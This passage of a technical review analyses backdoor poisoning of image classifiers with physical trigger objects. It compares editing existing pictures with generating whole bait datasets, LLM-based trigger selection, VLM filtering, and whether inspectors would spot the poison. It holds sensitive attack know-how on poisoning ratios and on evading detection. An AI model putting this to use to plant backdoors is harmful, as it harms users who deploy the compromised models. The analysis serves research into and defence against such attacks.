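| Task | Poisoning ratio | Edited test pictures | Printed and re-photographed | Real objects |
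|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification of dogs and food | 5% | 87–95% | 93–98% | 59–68% |
| Detection, objects missed | 10% | 96–98% | 95–99% | 98–99% |
| Detection, objects misnamed | 10% | 81–85% | 73–80% | 70–74% |
| Face verification | 1% | 91–99% | 84–94% | 81–92% |

Making a detector miss an object is easier than making it mislabel one. Wang and colleagues explain that a detector learns to ignore an object by treating it as background, which is plentiful in training images. To learn a wrong label, it needs examples in which the bounding box is in the right place, and these are much rarer.

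The detection results in the table are for the YOLOv4 detector. On another detector, Faster R-CNN, with the same poisoning ratio, VSSC made only 61 to 70 percent of objects disappear in edited pictures, while two older attacks reached 92 percent. An older attack that adds a faint wave pattern also still worked fairly well on Faster R-CNN after printing. It made the detector misname objects 76 percent of the time, compared with 89 to 94 percent for VSSC.

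The face experiment includes a comparison between drawing an object and pasting it. For one of the older attacks, Wang and colleagues photographed the green glasses they later used in the real-world test, cut them out and pasted them onto faces. VSSC drew its own green glasses. Both methods succeeded on 91 percent of edited test pictures. When people wore the real glasses, the drawn version succeeded 81 percent of the time and the pasted version 63 percent, even though the pasted version had trained on that exact pair.

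This supports the argument for variation, but the test used only 50 photographs with triggers and 50 without, which the researchers combined into pairs. Two of the older attacks also scored just under 50 percent on both edited and printed pictures, so a failed attack may score near 50 percent rather than near zero.

Wenger and colleagues found that pasted sunglasses worked about as well as real ones. But they poisoned a much larger share of a small dataset, which may have made up for the lack of variation.

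### Where editing fails

An editing model may fail to add the object. The attacker then has a picture of a cat with no ball, labelled "dog", which is an ordinary labelling mistake and teaches the network nothing about balls. If a third of the 50 edits in a dataset of 1,000 pictures fail this way, the effective poisoning ratio falls from 5 percent to about 3.3 percent, and a curator could still find the wrong labels. The failure rate depends on the object. In trials on the food pictures, Wang and colleagues successfully inserted nuts 86 percent of the time but ice cubes only 5 percent of the time.

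Some trigger objects do not suit every class. In a dataset of animals and vehicles, the editor could add a red flower to both, but the flowers looked out of place on some vehicles, and it could not sensibly add a collar to a car. When Wang and colleagues put a trigger only on the animals, the backdoor worked well for those classes, so an attacker can leave out classes that do not suit the trigger.

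Edited objects can also be too small or too far back. Yang and colleagues, who used an instruction-based editor, found that their tennis balls were usually small and their books often ended up in the background. They consider this the main reason their edited poison was weaker than their generated poison. Standard training crops pictures at random, which makes the problem worse because objects near the edge often disappear. Wang and colleagues therefore moved the patch towards the centre of the picture in their tests of BadNets.

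Other failures damage the picture itself. Yang and colleagues found that some edited pictures had unnatural-looking parts and others had lost their main subject. Brooks and colleagues report that InstructPix2Pix sometimes changes the picture far too much or fails to isolate the object the user named. It also handles counting and instructions about position poorly, so asking for a ball "on the left" may not put it there.

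### How far newer editors have reduced the failures

Image editors have improved greatly since these experiments. *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026) tested old and new editors on the same tasks and gave each three scores for general edits. On the first score, InstructPix2Pix got 1.48, Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 got 4.61, and Google's Nano Banana Pro got 4.81. The Qwen model's weights are openly available, so an attacker could run it privately on a whole dataset.

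Adding objects is now one of the easier image-editing tasks. In one comparison in the *FireRed-Image-Edit-1.0 Technical Report* (2026), Nano Banana Pro scored 4.66 for adding an object, compared with 4.48 overall and 3.42 for extracting an object.

Editing models still sometimes fail to add the requested object. *Banana100* (2026) edited the same picture repeatedly with Nano Banana Pro. In one run, the model was told to add an apple to a picture of seven. For three steps in a row, its summary gave the new total as eight, but no apple appeared, and the next edit added a whole row. In another run, the model sometimes replaced a fruit instead of adding one. Repeated editing builds up noise that makes such errors more likely, whereas a poisoner would edit each picture only once. Even so, the false totals show that a model's report of its own edit is not a reliable check.

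Small objects remain difficult to edit. *DLEBench* (Hong, Ai and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,889 tasks in which the object to edit usually fills less than 1 percent of the picture. The best of the ten editors tested, Gemini-3-Pro, averaged 65.55 points, and GPT-Image-1 averaged 40.25. Typical errors were editing the wrong object and changing too much. These tasks alter existing objects, so they are only indirect evidence about adding a small ball. The closest task, changing the number of objects, was the hardest for most of the editors, and none scored above 46 on it.

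*PaintBench* (Xu, Brown and colleagues, 2026) measured how precisely models edit images of simple shapes on plain or striped backgrounds, where every instruction has exactly one correct result. The score is the number of correctly changed pixels divided by the sum of those that should have changed and those that changed by mistake. InstructPix2Pix scored 0.3 percent, and the best model, Nano Banana 2, scored 17.1 percent. For drawing new shapes, the two models scored 1.2 and 15.7 percent.

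Such low scores matter little for the trigger, since a ball a few pixels from the intended spot can still serve as one. The unwanted changes matter more. When an edit should have affected less than about 0.1 percent of the picture, the editing models typically changed 50 to 1,400 times as many pixels as necessary, depending on the model. For the largest edits, they changed one to eight times as many as necessary.

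An editor that slightly alters the whole picture leaves traces in every poisoned example, and a classifier can learn them along with the ball. The same traces appear in edited test pictures but not in photographs, which may partly explain why VSSC did so much worse on real flowers than on drawn ones.

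## Generating a poisoned dataset from class names

Image editing keeps most of a real photograph, but an attacker with label-only access has no photographs to edit. The attacker has to generate every image in the dataset, including the background, from a written description.

### From a description to a picture

For this case, Yang and colleagues used Stable Diffusion, which follows the three-part design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). A text encoder turns the description into lists of numbers, roughly one list per word. A denoising network works on a small grid of numbers, called the latent, instead of pixels. A decoder then expands the finished grid into a picture.

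Suppose the description mentions a cat, a tennis ball and a lawn. The words enter at each denoising step through cross-attention, which scores how well each cell of the grid matches each word. If s is the score of one cell for one word, the weight of that word in that cell is

weight = exp(s) / (sum of exp(s) over all words)

A cell with scores of 2 for "ball", 1 for "cat" and 0 for "lawn" would get 67 percent of its text information from "ball", 24 percent from "cat" and 9 percent from "lawn". As shapes form, different words start to control different parts of the picture.

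Each description must specify the class, the trigger object, and the setting. For a clean picture, the attacker leaves out the trigger. Settings and poses must vary between descriptions, or the pictures will look alike. A generated picture may not include everything in its description, and Yang and colleagues found some that were missing the trigger or the main subject.

### Why the clean pictures must be generated too

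An attacker who edits an existing dataset changes only a small part of it, but the publisher of a bait dataset has to supply the clean pictures too. The classifier learns the ordinary classes from these, and without them nobody would have a reason to use the dataset. They also show cats, bags and chairs with no ball, so that the ball distinguishes the poisoned pictures.

Using one generator for both the clean and the poisoned images keeps the classifier from learning to react to the look of generated pictures instead of to the ball. If the clean images were real photographs and only the poison were generated, the classifier might learn that look, which a photograph of a real ball would not have.

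Yang and colleagues used 18,741 training pictures across five classes, or about 3,750 per class. A generated dataset with 3,750 pictures per class has 18,750 in total. At a poisoning ratio of 10 percent, 1,875 contain the trigger and 16,875 are clean. The attacker has to generate both kinds, which is ten times as many pictures as someone who edits 10 percent of an existing dataset has to make.

If the target class is "dog" and the poison comes evenly from the other four classes, each of those classes supplies about 469 pictures. The "dog" label then covers 3,750 realistic pictures of dogs and 1,875 pictures of a cat, bag, bottle or chair with a ball, so a third of the pictures under that label would be visibly mislabeled. Lu and colleagues consider dirty labels ineffective when people train on generated pictures, because the mismatch is so obvious.

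### Worse results on real photographs

A classifier trained on generated pictures usually does worse on real photographs than one trained on real pictures, and this was also true of the label-only classifiers of Yang and colleagues. To explain this, they cite *Fake it till you make it*, in which Sariyildiz, Alahari and colleagues (2022) tried to replace ImageNet with pictures that Stable Diffusion generated from its class names. They generated as many pictures per class as ImageNet has, trained a standard network on them from scratch, and tested it on real photographs.

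On a subset of 100 classes, the network trained on real pictures classified 87.4 percent of the photographs correctly. The network trained on synthetic pictures reached 43.1 percent when the pictures were generated from only class names with the generator's default settings. Weaker guidance raised this to 63.5 percent, and also adding dictionary definitions of the classes and using 50 times as many pictures gave the best result, 73.3 percent. On all 1,000 classes, the best synthetic dataset gave 42.9 percent, compared with 76 to 80 percent for real data.

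Generating ten times as many images raised accuracy from 64.8 to 72.4 percent, but going from ten to fifty times as many added less than one percentage point. An attacker therefore cannot close the gap just by generating more images.

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now*, measured this more systematically. Up to about four million pictures, they found that a classifier's loss L, a measure of its errors, falls with the number of training pictures D according to a power law:

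L ∝ (1/D)ᵏ

The exponent k was usually smaller for synthetic images than for real ones. As a hypothetical example, doubling the dataset would cut the loss by 19 percent if k were 0.3, but by only 10 percent if k were 0.15.

### Causes of the gap

Sariyildiz and colleagues noticed that generated pictures of a class tend to look alike, with the object usually centred and easy to see. ImageNet photographs show more settings and backgrounds, and often several objects of the same class. A classifier trained only on well-framed dogs has had few training examples of dogs partly hidden behind objects such as chairs.

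Guidance makes this worse. Written as probabilities, the rule by Ho and Salimans steers the sampler roughly towards pictures x in proportion to

P(x | c) · P(c | x)ʷ

where c is the description and w is the guidance weight. The second factor measures how clearly the picture matches the description. Suppose a portrait of a dog and a picture of a half-hidden dog are equally likely without guidance, and that P(c | x) is 0.9 for the portrait and 0.6 for the other. With w = 5, the portrait becomes (0.9 / 0.6)⁵, or about 7.6, times as likely. *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance* (2025) shows the same effect on a simple two-dimensional example, in which guidance removes outliers but crowds the samples into the centre of each class.

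Guidance can also be too weak. Fan and colleagues generated ImageNet in 54 ways and scored each version for variety and for how reliably an existing classifier recognised the pictures. As they strengthened guidance, the pictures became easier to recognise but less varied, and the accuracy of classifiers trained on them, measured on real photographs, first rose and then fell. For a poisoner, weak guidance also makes the trigger object less certain to appear.

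Class names can be ambiguous. "Papillon" is a dog breed in ImageNet but also the French word for butterfly, and Stable Diffusion generated butterflies. Sariyildiz and colleagues fixed such errors by adding the broader category or a definition to the prompt. At the default guidance strength, definitions raised accuracy on the 100 classes from 43.1 to 47.9 percent. A bait publisher can choose unambiguous classes, but an attacker who copies the labels of someone else's dataset may misread them.

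The generator cannot depict some other classes well even when their names are clear. Fan and colleagues consider this the main reason that synthetic images train classifiers less well than real ones. When they compared individual classes, the benefit of adding more images depended on how recognisable the generated objects were, and hardly at all on how varied they were.

Differences in style also matter. Some of the pictures of pirate ships were illustrations, and a description of the class made them look more like photographs. Finer differences are harder to remove. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) compressed real photographs with Stable Diffusion's encoder, expanded them again, and trained a classifier on the results. Accuracy fell from 73.0 to 70.5 percent, even though the process involved no text or denoising. When they kept only the fine detail,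 accuracy fell from 51.6 to 37.6 percent.

### Newer generators have not closed the gap

Image generators have improved enormously since 2022, so one might expect the problem to have shrunk. Adamkiewicz and colleagues tested this with thirteen open generators released between 2022 and 2025. They used each one to make 500 pictures for each of 200 ImageNet classes from the class names, trained a classifier on them, and tested it on real photographs. They also tested it on further pictures from the same generator. Six of the generators illustrate the trend:

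| Source of training pictures | Released | Accuracy on real photographs | Accuracy on pictures from the same generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | 73.0% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 2023 | 30.5% | 83.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2024 | 28.2% | 77.6% |
| Flux-dev | 2024 | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Lumina 2.0 | 2025 | 24.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9% | 97.9% |

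The oldest generator gave the best training data and one of the newest gave the worst. Newer models follow descriptions more closely and produce more attractive pictures, but given only a class name, they produce nearly the same picture each time, often with a plain or blurred background. Classifiers trained on real photographs recognised the generated pictures easily, so the individual pictures were mostly convincing, but together they covered too little of the variety in real photographs.

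Detailed descriptions helped, especially with the newer models, although they barely improved texture and fine detail. Adamkiewicz and colleagues got these descriptions by having a language model caption real ImageNet pictures. A label-only attacker does not have those pictures and would have to invent thousands of varied scenes instead. The experiment excluded commercial generators, which might do better.

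One commercial generator, OpenAI's gpt-image-1.5, did poorly on a harder task. In *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains*, Zhang, Hussing and colleagues (2026) wanted to recognise injuries in pictures from disaster exercises with actors and dummies, and had 362 real pictures. They gave the generator some 2,000 different descriptions, varying the person's age and gender and the background, but the generated pictures still looked alike. The pictures also had too little dirt over the wounds and no awkward camera angles.

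Adding these generated pictures to the real ones gave an average recall of 82.5 percent for severe bleeding, perhaps because the generator exaggerated the wounds. Average recall is the share of each class that the classifier finds, averaged over the classes. For torso injuries, average recall was 47 percent, slightly below the 50 percent expected from guessing. None of the seven generation methods tested consistently beat AugMix, an ordinary technique that distorts and blends copies of the real pictures.

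Synthetic pictures can be better training data than real ones. In *SynGallery* (2026), a system for recognising paintings scored 73.5 when trained on synthetic pictures and 67.2 when trained on the same number of catalogue photographs. But the synthetic pictures were views of the paintings in a virtual gallery, made from the catalogue photographs, and a label-only attacker has no such photographs.

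### Large triggers in the foreground

Poisoned images are easier for the attacker to generate than clean ones. Yang and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion usually drew the tennis ball or book large and in the foreground, unlike their editing model. They did not test why, but there are several likely reasons.

A text-to-image model will probably make the ball more prominent than an image editor would, because it composes the whole scene from a description that names only a few things, while an editor has to fit the ball into an existing scene. The text-to-image model also learned from photographs, and *Corner Cases* (2025) notes that people tend to put whatever interests them in the centre of the picture. Guidance probably adds to this effect, since a picture with a prominent ball matches the description more clearly than one with a yellow dot in the grass.

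Small objects are also hard to generate. According to *TOGBench* (2026), a paper on aerial pictures, an object less than about eight pixels wide may not fill one cell of the latent grid. In a picture 512 pixels wide with eight-pixel cells, a ball 16 pixels across covers about 2 × 2 cells, and one 128 pixels across covers about 16 × 16. The model therefore has only about four cells to represent the small ball's shape, colour and seam. Small objects also contribute little to the training loss, so training does less to improve how the model draws them.

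A larger trigger is generally easier for a classifier to learn. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) found that classifiers learned the backdoor faster when the trigger was larger or more visible. *SoK* (2023), a comparison of triggers in image classification, found that trigger size affected attack success more than the poisoning ratio did. Raising the ratio could improve the attack greatly when the trigger was small but made almost no difference when it was large. A large ball is also more likely to survive random cropping.

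These experiments used digital patterns. *BadFusion* (2024) attacked systems that combine camera pictures with laser measurements, and found that a trigger 15 pixels wide sometimes worked better than one 20 pixels wide. The number of trigger pixels that reached the model varied more with the larger trigger, so the pattern was less consistent. Generated balls also vary in size and position, though a classifier probably needs some of that variation to recognise a real ball. A classifier trained only on large balls may not react to a small, distant one, so the attacker may have to place the real ball close to the camera.

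### Whether the victim would notice

A backdoor is useful to the attacker only if somebody deploys the model. A user who trains a model on a bait dataset and tests it on a few hundred photographs may find it performs badly and discard it without suspecting an attack.

The user might not test the classifier on real photographs. People often check a model by testing it on a held-out part of the dataset, which hides the problem when the dataset is generated. The classifier trained on Qwen-Image pictures scored 97.9 percent on pictures from the same source but failed on nine out of ten photographs, and a user who saw only the first result would not know about the failures. However, the attacker gains little if the model fails so often in use that its owner withdraws it.

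Users in fields with little data have a better reason for not testing on real pictures. *CytoDiff* (2025), which generated pictures of blood cells, had as few as 16 real pictures for some cell types. A test set of real pictures would have contained only three or four for each of these types, so the researchers added synthetic ones. But a test on four real pictures would also reveal little, since a classifier that is right 60 percent of the time has a 48 percent chance of getting at least three of them right.

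This makes bait datasets more plausible in medicine than in recognizing cats and dogs. Collecting real medical data is also slow. Zhang and colleagues got only 8 to 16 usable pictures from about four hours of staging injuries, while each generation method they ran on their own hardware produced at least 2,000 pictures per class in under 48 hours on one graphics processor. But their results also suggest that generators produce poor training data for such fields, so the users least able to test a bait dataset are likely to be offered one of the worst.

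Attackers might improve a generated dataset by adding their own real pictures. Fan and colleagues trained CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, on a million captions. Average accuracy on 15 tasks was 7.9 percent with synthetic pictures, 9.9 percent with real ones and 16.5 percent with both. With 371 million captions, adding synthetic pictures to real ones made almost no difference. In *CLUE* (2025), a study of medical pictures, adding 2,700 synthetic pictures to 2,700 real ones raised the score from 93.81 to 94.76, but replacing more than half of the real pictures with synthetic ones reduced performance.

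The benefit depends on the generator and the ratio of synthetic to real pictures. In the injury study, average recall with the commercial generator was highest, at 59.3 percent, with two synthetic pictures for every real one, and fell to 51.2 percent with ten. *Beyond Real Data* (2025) found that adding more synthetic pictures improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 if the generator's output was close to the real data. The researchers had trained that generator on other real pictures from CIFAR-10.

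Adding real pictures also lowers the poisoning ratio. If the user adds 18,750 of them to the bait dataset in the earlier example, the ratio falls from 10 to 5 percent. The backdoor may still survive, as the one planted by Lu and colleagues did when half of the training pictures were real, although its trigger was a digital pattern. Adding real pictures could also help the attacker by making the model good enough to deploy.

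Some users would train a network on the bait dataset and then fit only its last layer to real pictures of their own classes. Sariyildiz and colleagues found that networks trained on synthetic pictures did about as well as conventional ones when used this way, so these users would not see a problem in the accuracy figures. But replacing the last layer removes the link to the attacker's target class, so the backdoor might not survive.

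### Little later work on this case

Hardly anyone seems to have followed up the label-only experiment by Yang and colleagues. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) uses the term "label-only" in a different sense. It studies defences against FLIP, an attack that changes the labels but not the images. The FLIP attacker trains models on a conventionally poisoned copy of the dataset, records how they develop during training, and then searches for wrong labels for the clean images that would make a new model develop in the same way. This attacker needs an existing set of images, whereas the attacker in Yang and colleagues' experiment has only the class names.

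Research on generated training data has mostly moved to other attacks. Lu and colleagues tamper with the generator, and *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) studies poisoned images with correct labels, used against victims who combine original and generated images. Neither tests a dataset in which every image is synthetic and the trigger is a real object.

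## Choosing the trigger object and discarding bad images

The attacker has to choose a trigger object before making any pictures, and afterwards throw out those in which the editor or generator failed. Earlier researchers did this work largely by hand. Wang and colleagues and Yang and colleagues automated it, but some of their methods require the attacker to have images.

### Choosing an object from the class names

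Wang and colleagues start with only the class names. They give these to the language model GPT-4 and ask for common objects that would look natural with all the classes. For the food dataset, whose classes include bread, soup and seafood, GPT-4 returned 14 suggestions, including nuts, napkins, candles and ice cubes.

An object that sounds suitable may still be hard to add to a picture, so the researchers had the editor insert each candidate into 15 pictures from each class. An automatic check decided which edits had worked. The researchers kept objects with an insertion success rate, the share of trial pictures that passed the check, above 0.5. Only four of the 14 food candidates qualified: nuts (0.86), strawberries (0.68), herbs (0.62) and blueberries (0.62). Bowls scored only 0.24, although they go with almost any food. The rate therefore depends on the editor as well as the object, and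 Wang and colleagues expect better editors to make more objects usable.

A low rate matters because failed edits reduce the poisoning ratio. Wang and colleagues selected 1.5 times as many pictures as they needed and allowed up to three attempts on each. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the attacker obtains this share of the planned poison, up to a maximum of 1:

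share = 1.5 · [1 − (1 − p)³]

With p = 0.5 the formula gives 1.31, which is more than enough. With the bowl's 0.24 it gives 0.84, so a planned poisoning ratio of 10 percent would fall to 8.4 percent. When Wang and colleagues tried the bowl, they reached 8.34 percent. They also tried a food bag on the dog pictures and reached only 0.91 percent. Both objects made much weaker triggers than those that had passed the trial.

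An attacker with label-only access can ask for suggested trigger objects but has no pictures to test them on. The closest substitute would be to generate some pictures with each candidate and count how many show both the object and the class.

### Choosing an object from the pictures

A list of class names contains no information about backgrounds. Yang and colleagues point out that a book suits a room but not a dataset full of water. They therefore use LLaVA, a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. It looks at each picture in the dataset and names five objects that would suit it. The researchers then count how often each object comes up and sort the objects into three bands:

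| Share | Compatibility | Reasoning of Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | High | The object is so common beside the subject that it would often activate the backdoor by accident |
| 10–50% | Moderate (preferred) | The object is common enough to look natural but does not activate the backdoor too often |
| Below 10% | Low | The object rarely appears beside the subject, so many pictures of the two together would look odd |

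They chose "book" because it was moderately compatible with all five of their classes. It was also the only object that ranked in the top five suggestions for every class. No object reached 50 percent for any class, so the upper limit excluded no objects in this experiment.

Yang and colleagues found some of the suggestions illogical, such as a blanket for a dog. Many dog owners would consider that pairing natural, so whether an object seems natural depends on who is judging.

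Yang and colleagues criticise the language-model method for ignoring backgrounds, but this criticism applies only to its first step. Wang and colleagues then test objects by inserting them into real pictures and checking, among other things, whether the object fits the background. Asking LLaVA about each picture also has the advantage of showing which pictures to edit. Yang and colleagues added books only to pictures for which LLaVA had suggested one.

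This method needs images, so it suits an attacker with dataset access. In the label-only case, Yang and colleagues have the attacker choose a trigger beforehand. That attacker also needs less advice about backgrounds, because they can generate a scene that suits a book, such as a cat in a living room, instead of having to find suitable photographs to edit.

### Accidental activation

The more natural an object looks beside the subject, the more likely it is to appear in ordinary pictures that the attacker didn't make or edit. If a share q of ordinary pictures contains the object, and the object activates the backdoor with probability s, then a share q · s of those pictures will activate it accidentally.

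Suppose a backdoored classifier sorts 10,000 household photos of cats. If the trigger is a book, which appears in 30 percent of the photos, and the backdoor activates on 70 percent of those, the classifier labels 2,100 cats as dogs, and its owner will soon notice. If the trigger is a tennis ball, which appears in 1 percent of the photos, and the backdoor activates on 80 percent of those, the classifier mislabels only 80 cats. A traffic cone would almost never activate the backdoor by accident, but dozens of training pictures of cats beside traffic cones would look strange.

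A common object also makes the backdoor harder to learn. If 30 percent of the 450 ordinary cat pictures in the earlier training set contain a book, then 135 pictures of a cat with a book are labelled "cat" and only the 50 poisoned ones are labelled "dog", so the book is weak evidence for the label "dog".

The bands measure how often a model suggests an object, not how often it actually appears in pictures. If they measured actual frequency, even the bottom of the preferred band would seem too high by this reasoning, because an object in 10 percent of ordinary pictures, with a backdoor that responds 80 percent of the time, would cause errors on 8 percent of them. In the experiment with edited books, clean accuracy stayed at about 93 percent. It would have fallen by roughly 18 points if books that could activate the backdoor had been in 30 percent of the test pictures.

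An attacker therefore wants an object that would look plausible in many scenes but appears in few of them. The suggestion count measures only plausibility. Yang and colleagues picked the tennis ball by hand. It was not among the top five suggestions for any class, yet it worked better than the book on real photographs.

To find existing images they could use as poison, Wenger and colleagues counted real objects instead. They linked two objects whenever both appeared in the same picture, weighted each link by the number of such pictures, and looked for objects with many strong links. One trigger they found was jeans, which appeared with skateboards, guitars and motorcycles. An attacker who can add objects could use the same counts to avoid frequent ones, but would need access to the images and labels for everything in them.

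Accidental activation is a greater problem when the trigger is something people wear. In *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, Dao, Le and colleagues (2024) note that innocent people wearing the trigger could activate the backdoor and report the fault. They therefore designed their attack to work for only one person or class.

The researchers also found that ordinary training pictures can lead a model to associate a trigger with a person, even without poisoning. For one pair of people, a model trained without any trigger pictures identified photographs of the first person wearing sunglasses as the second person 26 percent of the time. The researchers suspect this happened because the second person's ordinary glasses resembled the sunglasses.

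Another way to reduce accidental activations is to make the trigger more specific. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* describes an automatic check that rejects a new trigger if it looks too much like natural patterns in the clean images. In *CIS-BA* (2025), an attack on object detectors, the trigger is a particular spatial relation between two objects, so their presence alone should not activate the backdoor. It still activated on 0.47 to 3.92 percent of video frames without that relation, mostly when the objects were close to the required arrangement. At 30 frames a second, even the lower rate would mean a false activation about every seven seconds on average.

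### Discarding failed pictures

Researchers usually judge image generators by two scores, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) and the Inception Score. For FID, a standard network turns each picture into a list of numbers. The score then compares the averages μ and the spreads Σ of these lists for real pictures (r) and generated ones (g):

FID = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½)

A lower value means the two collections are more alike. But one cat without its ball among 1,875 pictures would hardly change a collection's average or spread.

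The Inception Score uses a classifier's predictions. Here p(y|x) is its prediction for picture x, p(y) is the average prediction over the collection, and KL measures how much the two differ:

Inception Score = exp( average of KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) )

The score is high when the classifier's prediction for each picture is confident and the collection covers many classes. For a single picture, the average prediction is that picture's own prediction, so the difference between them is zero and the score is always 1. Neither score uses the written description, so neither can be used to check whether the ball is there.

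Wang and colleagues use a vision-language model, GPT-4 in their experiments, to answer yes-or-no questions about whether each picture contains the trigger and whether the trigger fits the background. If any answer is no, the attacker reruns the editor, and discards the picture if the last attempt fails. The check improved attack success on edited test pictures in every comparison, by up to ten percentage points.

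Yang and colleagues rank the pictures instead, using a model that predicts which images people prefer. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, trained it on 136,892 comparisons between generated pictures. Annotators saw several pictures for the same description, rated how well each one matched the description, how faithfully it showed its objects and whether it was harmless, and then ranked them. The model f gives a score to a picture x with description T. For each pair in which people preferred xᵢ to xⱼ, training reduces

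loss = −log σ( f(T, xᵢ) − f(T, xⱼ) )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). The value of σ works as the predicted chance that a person prefers the first picture. If the scores are 1.2 and 0.2, the difference is 1 and the chance is 73 percent.

ImageReward agreed with people on 65.1 percent of the test pairs, about as often as two annotators agreed with each other. It is more useful for finding bad pictures than you would expect from this figure. When Xu and colleagues had it rank eight pictures, it put people's least favorite last 49 percent of the time (12.5 percent would be chance) and in the bottom half 89 percent of the time.

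However, a ranking doesn't set a minimum standard. If an attacker needs 80 pictures and 30 of 100 edits lack a ball, keeping the top 80 lets in ten without one even if the ranking is perfect. A perfect yes-or-no check would keep only the 70 with a ball. A picture without the trigger is useless to the attacker however good it looks, but ImageReward may rank a good-looking picture of a cat without a ball above a clumsy one with a ball. This is because its annotators were told to put realism ahead of matching the description in most cases.

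Both filters work with either kind of access, since they need only the new picture and the names of what it should contain. But selecting the highest-scoring pictures probably favours clear, conventional compositions. Generated datasets already lack variety, so this could make a classifier trained on them worse at recognising real scenes.

### Attractive pictures with wrong labels

Yang and colleagues' generated pictures scored higher than their edited ones on ImageReward, which is weak evidence that inspectors would find the generated pictures less suspicious. Xu and colleagues trained ImageReward to predict which of several generated pictures people like best, not to tell suspicious photographs from innocent ones. All of the training pictures were generated. Most showed people, art or outdoor scenes, and animals made up less than 5 percent of the descriptions.

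The size of the trigger may also explain part of the difference. Yang and colleagues scored each picture against a short description that named the class and the trigger. A large ball in the foreground matches this description better than a small one in the grass, and the generated balls were usually larger. Their larger size could also make the trigger easier for an inspector to spot.

More importantly, ImageReward isn't given the dataset label. If a poisoned picture of a cat is labeled "dog", ImageReward still scores how well the picture matches "cat" and "tennis ball". The picture can therefore get an excellent score even though its label is obviously wrong. Dao and colleagues note that these mislabeled pictures are even easier to remove when they all contain the same visible object.

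In the earlier example of a generated dataset with 10 percent poison, a third of the pictures labelled "dog" show something else. An inspector who checks ten of them at random has a 98 percent chance of seeing at least one wrong label, since (2/3)¹⁰ is about 0.02. Better image quality does not change this figure, and may make the cat easier to recognise.

Yang and colleagues did not test their pictures on human inspectors. In the test by Wang and colleagues, people could not reliably tell added harnesses from real ones, but that test also measured only how natural the object looked. An inspector who thinks the harness is real may still notice that the dog is not a Maltese.

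## Editing and generation compared in one experiment

Wang and colleagues edited existing pictures but did not generate whole datasets, so their results can't be used to compare the two methods directly. Yang and colleagues tested both methods on the same five classes, with the same trigger objects, type of classifier and real photographs. Generation produced a stronger backdoor than editing with one object but a weaker one with the other, for which they tested both methods at only one ratio. Classifiers trained on generated pictures were always much less accurate on real photographs than those trained on edited pictures.

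### Set-up

The classes were dogs, cats, bags, bottles and chairs from ImageNet, with 18,741 training pictures and 750 test pictures. The target class was "dog", and the trigger was a tennis ball or a book. Yang and colleagues trained the classifier, a fairly small standard network called ResNet-18, with the same settings each time.

For the dataset-access case, the researchers inserted the trigger into ImageNet pictures with InstructDiffusion, an instruction-based editor from 2023. For the label-only case, they generated pictures with a version of Stable Diffusion. They filtered both sets of pictures with ImageReward. They tested two triggers, poisoning 5 or 10 percent of the data with edited pictures, or using generated pictures at five rates from 10 to 50 percent. The paper gives one result for each of the fourteen combinations.

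The team then photographed real objects with seven phones and a compact camera. They took 332 photographs without a trigger, 606 with a tennis ball and 292 with a book. The paper gives the last total as 238, but its figures for the five classes add up to 292. All three sets include dogs, although "dog" is the target class.

### Results on all four measures

| Method | Trigger | Poisoning ratio | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Real-photo accuracy | Real-photo success rate |
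|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing | Ball | 5% | 94.27% | 76.80% | 81.65% | 80.53% |
| Editing | Ball | 10% | 94.93% | 80.20% | 78.59% | 81.70% |
| Editing | Book | 5% | 93.20% | 75.60% | 79.20% | 66.47% |
| Editing | Book | 10% | 92.80% | 77.00% | 78.59% | 71.08% |
| Generation | Ball | 10% | 99.57% | 88.03% | 58.41% | 91.51% |
| Generation | Ball | 20% | 99.47% | 90.40% | 58.41% | 94.84% |
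| Generation | Ball | 30% | 99.63% | 88.17% | 61.16% | 92.35% |
| Generation | Ball | 40% | 99.67% | 89.33% | 55.66% | 91.68% |
| Generation | Ball | 50% | 99.60% | 88.57% | 58.41% | 86.36% |
| Generation | Book | 10% | 99.83% | 96.93% | 61.16% | 57.84% |
| Generation | Book | 20% | 99.87% | 97.77% | 61.16% | 74.22% |
| Generation | Book | 30% | 99.73% | 98.37% | 64.22% | 83.97% |
| Generation | Book | 40% | 99.73% | 98.30% | 61.47% | 83.28% |
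| Generation | Book | 50% | 99.53% | 98.47% | 58.72% | 74.91% |

The real photographs give the fairest comparison because every classifier was tested on the same ones. The attack success rates in the middle of the table were measured on edited test pictures for one method and on generated test pictures for the other. Some edited test pictures may lack the trigger because the edit failed, which may partly explain why the backdoors made with edited images succeeded on only 76 to 80 percent of them.

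### The two methods at a ratio of 10 percent

Both methods appear in the table only at a poisoning ratio of 10 percent. With the tennis ball, generation succeeded on 91.51 percent of the real photographs and editing on 81.70 percent. With the book, editing did better, at 71.08 percent against 57.84 percent.

Chance in the selection of photographs probably does not explain either gap. The gaps are 9.8 percentage points for the ball and 13.2 for the book, and their standard errors would be about 2 and 4 points if the photographs were independent. The uncertainty is larger if many of the photographs show the same few objects, and the calculation also leaves out random differences between training runs.

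With more poison, the generated book's success rate rose to 74 percent at a poisoning ratio of 20 percent and 84 percent at 30 percent, then fell to 75 percent at 50 percent. At such ratios, however, the wrong labels become hard to miss. In the earlier example of 18,750 generated pictures with 3,750 genuine dogs, a ratio of 30 percent puts 5,625 other pictures under the label "dog", so three in five pictures with that label would show something else.

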